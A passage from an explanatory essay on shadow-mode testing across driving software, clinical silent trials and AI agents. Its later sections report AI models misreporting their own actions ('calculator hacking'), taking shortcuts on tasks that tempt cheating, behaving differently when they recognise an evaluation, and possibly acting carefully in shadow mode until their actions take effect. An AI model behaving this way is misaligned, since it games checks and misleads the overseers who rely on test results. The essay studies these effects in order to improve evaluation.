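It is also uncertain how severe an accident the driver prevented. *How Stochastic can Help to Introduce Automated Driving* (Wachenfeld, 2017), another Darmstadt thesis, points out that when test drivers take over from an automated car in danger, engineers have to reconstruct how bad the accident would have been before they can compare the software with human drivers. The same applies when a driver in a shadow test brakes for a hazard that the software missed, which might have led to anything from a dented bumper to a death.

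Engineers can create rare events instead of waiting for them. At Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre, a real automated vehicle drives among virtual ones that researchers have trained to produce challenging situations. This lets researchers see how the vehicle's actions affect the course of a dangerous encounter, but someone has to decide which situations matter. Feng Guo, a data scientist quoted in Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver’s test for automated vehicles* (2026), calls the choice of scenarios one of the key questions. Shadow mode can help with that choice, because a fleet encounters situations that no test designer thought of.

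It is also unreasonable to expect mileage alone to prove that a car is safe. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion among safety engineers, objected that Kalra and Paddock's calculation ignores everything known about a car except how far it has driven without an accident. Nobody would put a vehicle on the road without other grounds for confidence, and accident-free driving adds to that confidence. The contributor conceded that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that how confident people can be after a safe driving record depends heavily on how confident they were beforehand.

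Wachenfeld concluded that real-world driving could not affordably prove an automated vehicle's safety before mass use. He proposed limiting the distance such vehicles may drive at first. Society would set a maximum number of accidents, and the distance limit would be low enough that the vehicles would be unlikely to exceed that maximum, even on a pessimistic estimate of the software's safety. As the vehicles drove, the estimate would become more precise and the limit could change. *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* similarly favours a closely tracked trial that ends quickly if there are too many incidents. Both proposals would expose the public to some risk.

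### People who rely on the software

In shadow mode, drivers have no reason to depend on the new software and may not know it is running, but that changes after release. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as over-reliance on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. The report, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses Tesla as its case study of bias among users.

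Changes in supervision can have a large effect on safety even if the software stays the same. Suppose the software makes a dangerous error every 10,000 km and an attentive supervisor corrects 99 out of 100, leaving one crash per million km. If the supervisor grows used to good performance and corrects only 90 out of 100, there will be one crash every 100,000 km, ten times as many. With no supervisor, there will be one every 10,000 km.

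Philip Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, made a similar argument about Tesla in July 2024, after one of its cars killed a motorcyclist while in "full self-driving" mode. According to ExpertFile's *Philip Koopman*, a profile that collects his press comments, he said the safety record Musk cited depended on a human supervising the system. Without data showing that the driver never has to supervise, he said, there was "no basis for claiming they're going to be acceptably safe". In the example, a company that recorded one crash per million km under supervision could not expect the same rate without it.

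Koopman's objection concerned software that was driving, and shadow mode partly avoids it. The car logs each of the software's decisions, whether or not the human would have corrected it, so a silent test could in principle find the error every 10,000 km that a good supervisor would conceal by correcting it. The test would find such errors only in situations that human driving produced, and it would have all the limits of an open loop. It could not show whether a supervisor would correct 99 errors out of 100 or only 90, because the software is not driving and there is nothing to supervise.

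Shadow mode cannot show how drivers will behave once the software acts, and this limitation matters more for some functions than others. Emergency braking acts rarely and leaves the person driving, so drivers have less opportunity to stop paying attention. Li Auto's accident figures after release also at least covered drivers and software together. Software that steers for hours gives its supervisor very little to do, and a manufacturer can learn how attentive that person remains only by observing people while the software drives.

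## How well does the method carry over to other AI systems?

Medical researchers also use shadow mode, which they usually call a silent trial. A model makes predictions from current patients' records as it would in normal use, but the clinicians treating those patients do not see the predictions. Medicine is the closest match to emergency braking because many of the decisions are independent of each other. A model's reading of one scan does not change the next patient's scan, so the open-loop problem is much smaller than for software that steers.

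Researchers at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, ran a model that predicts how long a heart patient will stay. According to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, the model made predictions at the start of 1,052 admissions in the first half of 2024. The researchers later compared these predictions with what happened, as Tesla did in its test of cut-ins. Hiding the predictions also kept them from influencing the outcome, since a team that knows a model expects a child to go home on Friday might plan the discharge for that day.

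Other trials have no such clear answer to check against. *The silent trial*, published in 2022, describes a model that looks for obstructed kidneys in ultrasound images. The researchers counted a case as an obstruction if the patient had surgery, but they acknowledged that the decision to operate depends on the surgeon's judgement, the patient's wishes and changing guidelines. The trial therefore partly measured whether the model agreed with surgeons.

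Treatment can also make a correct prediction look wrong. Suppose a model silently predicts that a patient will deteriorate, and a doctor who has noticed the same signs gives a drug that prevents it. The log will show a false alarm, much as it might when a driver brakes in time.

### From stored records to live patients

A recent trial in Boston shows how much a silent stage can reveal. Immune checkpoint inhibitors, a class of cancer drugs, cause harmful immune reactions in up to 40% of patients, and staff often have to find these reactions by reading clinical notes. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads the notes instead. The system splits the work among several instances of a language model, which detect a reaction, grade its severity, and record whether the clinician blamed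 the drug and how certain the clinician was.

The system's F1 score combines precision with recall, the share of real cases it finds. A perfect system scores 1, and one that scores 0.9 with equal precision and recall misses one real case in ten. On 263 stored notes, the system scored 0.92 for detecting current reactions. It then ran silently on 884 new notes over three months in 2025, scoring 0.72 for current reactions and 0.79 for past ones.

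The 0.92 and the 0.72 are not strictly comparable, because the later score combines detection with the labels for cause and certainty. But those labels had also scored 0.92 and 0.93 on the stored notes, so combining them is unlikely to explain the whole drop. Gallifant and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to differences in the silent-phase notes, which clinicians had written later, on different templates and about a wider range of symptoms. The researchers had also refined the system's instructions on only 26 notes, all from patients with one type of reaction. In the silent phase, the system did worst on severity, matching human review in 62% of cases, compared with 87% for cause.

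Performance does not always drop. *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* describes a model that predicts the results of a genetic test for blood cancers. The model scored 0.77 on new cases and 0.76 on old ones, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. But the 95% confidence interval for the new cases ran from 0.66 to 0.87, so the study could have missed a sizeable drop.

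The research is too varied to give one figure for how large the drop usually is. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review that covers silent evaluations, was designed to map the studies rather than pool their results, because their designs and terminology differ so much.

### Approval without a silent stage

In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot that lets an AI system from the company Nolla Health write first prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists the acne pilot as one of three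 new pilots in the state, along with pilots for prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy plans.

Nolla's deployment is staged, but no stage uses shadow mode. Its first patients can receive the treatment that the AI chose as soon as a physician approves it, whereas Li Auto's network ran for 10 million km before it could brake.

The samples are also small. By the rule of three, if no harmful errors were found in 100 patients, the upper limit on the rate of such errors would be 3%. With 500 patients, it would be 0.6%. Those limits assume that the physician recognises every error, which is less certain when the physician has already seen the AI's answer.

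The Boston researchers had 17 clinical research staff label 20 notes, some with the AI's answers in front of them and some without. With the AI's answers, median time per note fell from about seven minutes to four. Agreement between staff on the severity of current reactions, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.22 to 0.85 on one set of notes and from 0.51 to 0.82 on the other. But the accuracy of those grades rose only from 76% to 81%, a difference that could be due to chance.

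Gallifant and colleagues think the staff probably anchored on the AI's suggestions, and they warn that reviewers may accept its mistakes without enough scrutiny. The AI did help with some labels, raising accuracy on the cause of current reactions from 84% to 93%. The experiment could not distinguish useful consistency from complacency. In Utah, a high approval rate in the first 100 cases would therefore be weaker evidence than the same rate of agreement between an AI and a physician who decided independently.

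A silent stage could have provided that independent comparison. The AI would have chosen treatments for patients who were seeing a dermatologist anyway, and a second dermatologist would have judged both prescriptions without knowing which was the AI's. The extra stage would have delayed the service and cost more. Utah's choice is easier to defend for acne creams, where most mistakes do limited harm, than it would be for drugs with dangerous side effects.

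### Agents that need the result of their last action

Shadow mode is also an established step in releasing software. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends it after offline tests, simulation and replay. Next comes a "canary" release, in which the new version controls a small part of the system, and then full deployment. Tesla followed a similar sequence. The textbook distinguishes shadow mode from A/B testing, in which some users get the new version and are exposed to its mistakes.

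Several authors now recommend shadow mode testing for AI agents, which carry out a task through a series of actions, such as searching records and sending emails. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, places it after red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the system. In shadow mode, the agent works on real inputs but cannot write to outside systems or do anything irreversible. According to the survey, this should show how often the agent meets unfamiliar inputs and whether it leaks private data.

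*The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which offers small and medium-sized companies a 90-day plan for their first agent, calls shadow mode "the most important discipline". It says silent running should expose missing data, invented facts, unreliable connections to other software, corrections that employees make without anyone noticing, and prompt injection, where text in an email or document tricks the agent into following someone else's instructions.

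These expectations are sensible, but the case for using shadow mode with agents still rests more on recommendations than on published measurements. The Boston system is a partial exception because it is built from agents and its designers measured its performance in shadow mode. However, it only labels notes and never has to act and then respond to the result.

Suppose a customer reports that a coat arrived torn, and an agent running in shadow mode handles the complaint. The agent looks up the order, which is harmless, and decides to refund the customer's card. Its next step depends on whether the payment goes through. If it does, the agent should confirm the refund to the customer, and if the card has expired, it should ask for other payment details. But in shadow mode the agent never sends the refund, so it has no result to act on.

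Meanwhile, the employee handling the case offers a replacement coat, and the customer accepts and asks when it will arrive. The silent agent now receives a question about an offer it did not make. Engineers can give it the real conversation up to that point and ask for its next decision. But this tests each decision separately, so they cannot tell whether the agent would have handled the whole refund correctly.

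An agent that usually makes the right decision at each step can still produce a poor result. If it takes the right step 98% of the time and a task needs 20 steps, it will complete only about 67% of tasks without an error, assuming the errors are independent. The agent may notice and repair some of those errors, but a test that restores the employee's version of events after every step cannot show how errors accumulate or whether the agent repairs them.

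The alternative is to run the agent in a copy of its environment, as the Darmstadt researchers did when they gave driving software a virtual car. OpenAI has tried this with coding agents. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, point out that letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. They used a second language model to imitate the responses the agent's tools would have given. This second model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

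The study used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. Another model was shown a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them. A score of 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart. This is a strong result for coding, where OpenAI had a full copy of the code. A shop testing an agent would also have to simulate its customers, whose replies depend on what the agent writes.

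*READY or Not* (2026) proposes using a testbed to qualify agents for a particular company task. The method runs the agent on sample cases, then selects the cheapest set of rules for human oversight that meets the company's risk limits. It freezes those rules, just as a driving test fixes the software version, and tests the agent and people together on new cases. The result still depends on how well the testbed represents the company's real work.

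A company can also let the agent propose each action and have an employee approve it. Approved refunds are then issued and the agent has to deal with the results, which solves the problem of the missing result. However, the employee sees the agent's answer before deciding, as the physicians in Utah do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing such approvals as an agent demonstrates its reliability.

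### When many answers are acceptable

In the refund example, the agent chose to return the money, while the employee offered a new coat, and company policy may allow both. A decision to brake is usually right or wrong once reviewers have defined when braking is needed, but a complaint can have several good answers, and two good replies will almost never use the same words.

*AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)* (2025) proposes a simple score that runs into this difficulty. During a shadow phase, the AI and a person both decide each case, and the person does not see the AI's decision. Every disagreement counts as a case that needs a human. The coefficient is the share of cases on which they agree, and the company deploys the system only if it reaches a target.

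Keeping the person's decision independent is a strength because it avoids the anchoring seen in Boston. But the score can be too low. If two experienced employees would choose the same remedy in only 800 of 1,000 cases, an agent as good as either of them would score about 0.8 and miss a target of 0.9, even if all its decisions were acceptable. The score can also be too high, because a fraudulent claim that both the agent and the employee approve counts in the agent's favour.

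Reviewers would learn more by judging each answer against the company's rules than by counting disagreements. They could check whether the agent identified the right customer, looked at the evidence, stayed within the refund limit and promised only what the company could deliver. This takes longer, and the reviewers need to agree on the rules. In Boston, staff who worked without the AI often disagreed about severity even though they had formal grades.

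### New versions of the model

Carmakers can keep their software unchanged during a test, but a company that builds its agent on another company's language model may have to switch to a new version when the supplier withdraws the old one. The new model may be better overall and still make mistakes the old one never made.

OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 in ChatGPT sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues call this "calculator hacking" and say it first appeared in that model, so a silent record of the previous version would not have revealed it.

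Their main method could have caught it. They take real conversations with an older model, keep everything up to one of the user's messages, and have the unreleased model write the next reply, which no user sees. This resembles shadow mode but uses recorded conversations instead of live ones. Developers can repeat it for every new version without waiting for new traffic. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists it among the company's methods for understanding how models behave in use.

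Williams and colleagues also compared their predictions with what happened after release, a comparison rarely made public for the driving tests. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour across several releases. When the real rate of one kind changed by a factor of at least 1.5, their predictions from replayed conversations had the direction of the change right 84% of the time.

Predicting the exact rate was harder. For GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, partly because many rates hardly changed. Its largest error was for calculator hacking, which it predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers traced most of their large errors to differences between the replay environment and the real one. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor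 of about 2.5.

Evidence can also become outdated while the model stays the same. For many kinds of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. Changes in the model's standing instructions or in what users asked may explain some of this. A company that rewrites its refund agent's instructions should therefore treat the agent's earlier record with some of the caution it would apply after changing the model.

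### Models that recognise a test

A braking network processes the same camera images whether or not its output reaches the brakes, so it cannot distinguish a test from real use. But a language model may detect from its instructions and surroundings that someone is evaluating it, and may behave differently as a result.

In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports the figure from *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The model did not necessarily conclude that it was in such an evaluation, and the figure does not measure how often it changed its behaviour.

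*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of attempts at a task that tempted models to cheat. The rate fell to 7% when the instructions included a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used a single task. But if a silent test made a model equally suspicious that it was being tested, the rate of cheating in the test's log could be nearly five times too low.

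Models can also do worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. A model's beliefs about the purpose of a test may therefore matter more than whether it knows it is being tested.

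Developers do not always report these effects. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, internal signs of test awareness were connected to a choice the model made. cheema objects that Anthropic said little about whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

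Live inputs should make a test harder for a model to recognise, because real requests lack many of the clues that mark a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, often because of obvious features such as exam-style questions, but only 5.4% of real conversations. On this and two related measures, results for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real use. A silent test on live requests would probably look at least as realistic, though that is an inference from recorded chats in which the model wrote one reply at a time.

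There are also reasons to doubt that live inputs are enough, though these too are arguments more than findings. The silent refund agent would receive either no payment confirmation or a simulated one, and a capable model might notice. It would also be continuing a conversation that someone else had handled up to that point. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that models' estimates of whether a transcript came from a test depended partly on which family of models had written it. The difference remained even after the researchers replaced the last nine messages.

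A model that recognised it was in shadow mode could behave carefully until its actions began to take effect, and the shadow-mode log would show no sign of this. Engineers could check for it by comparing the log with the model's first real actions on similar cases, while an employee still had to approve each action.
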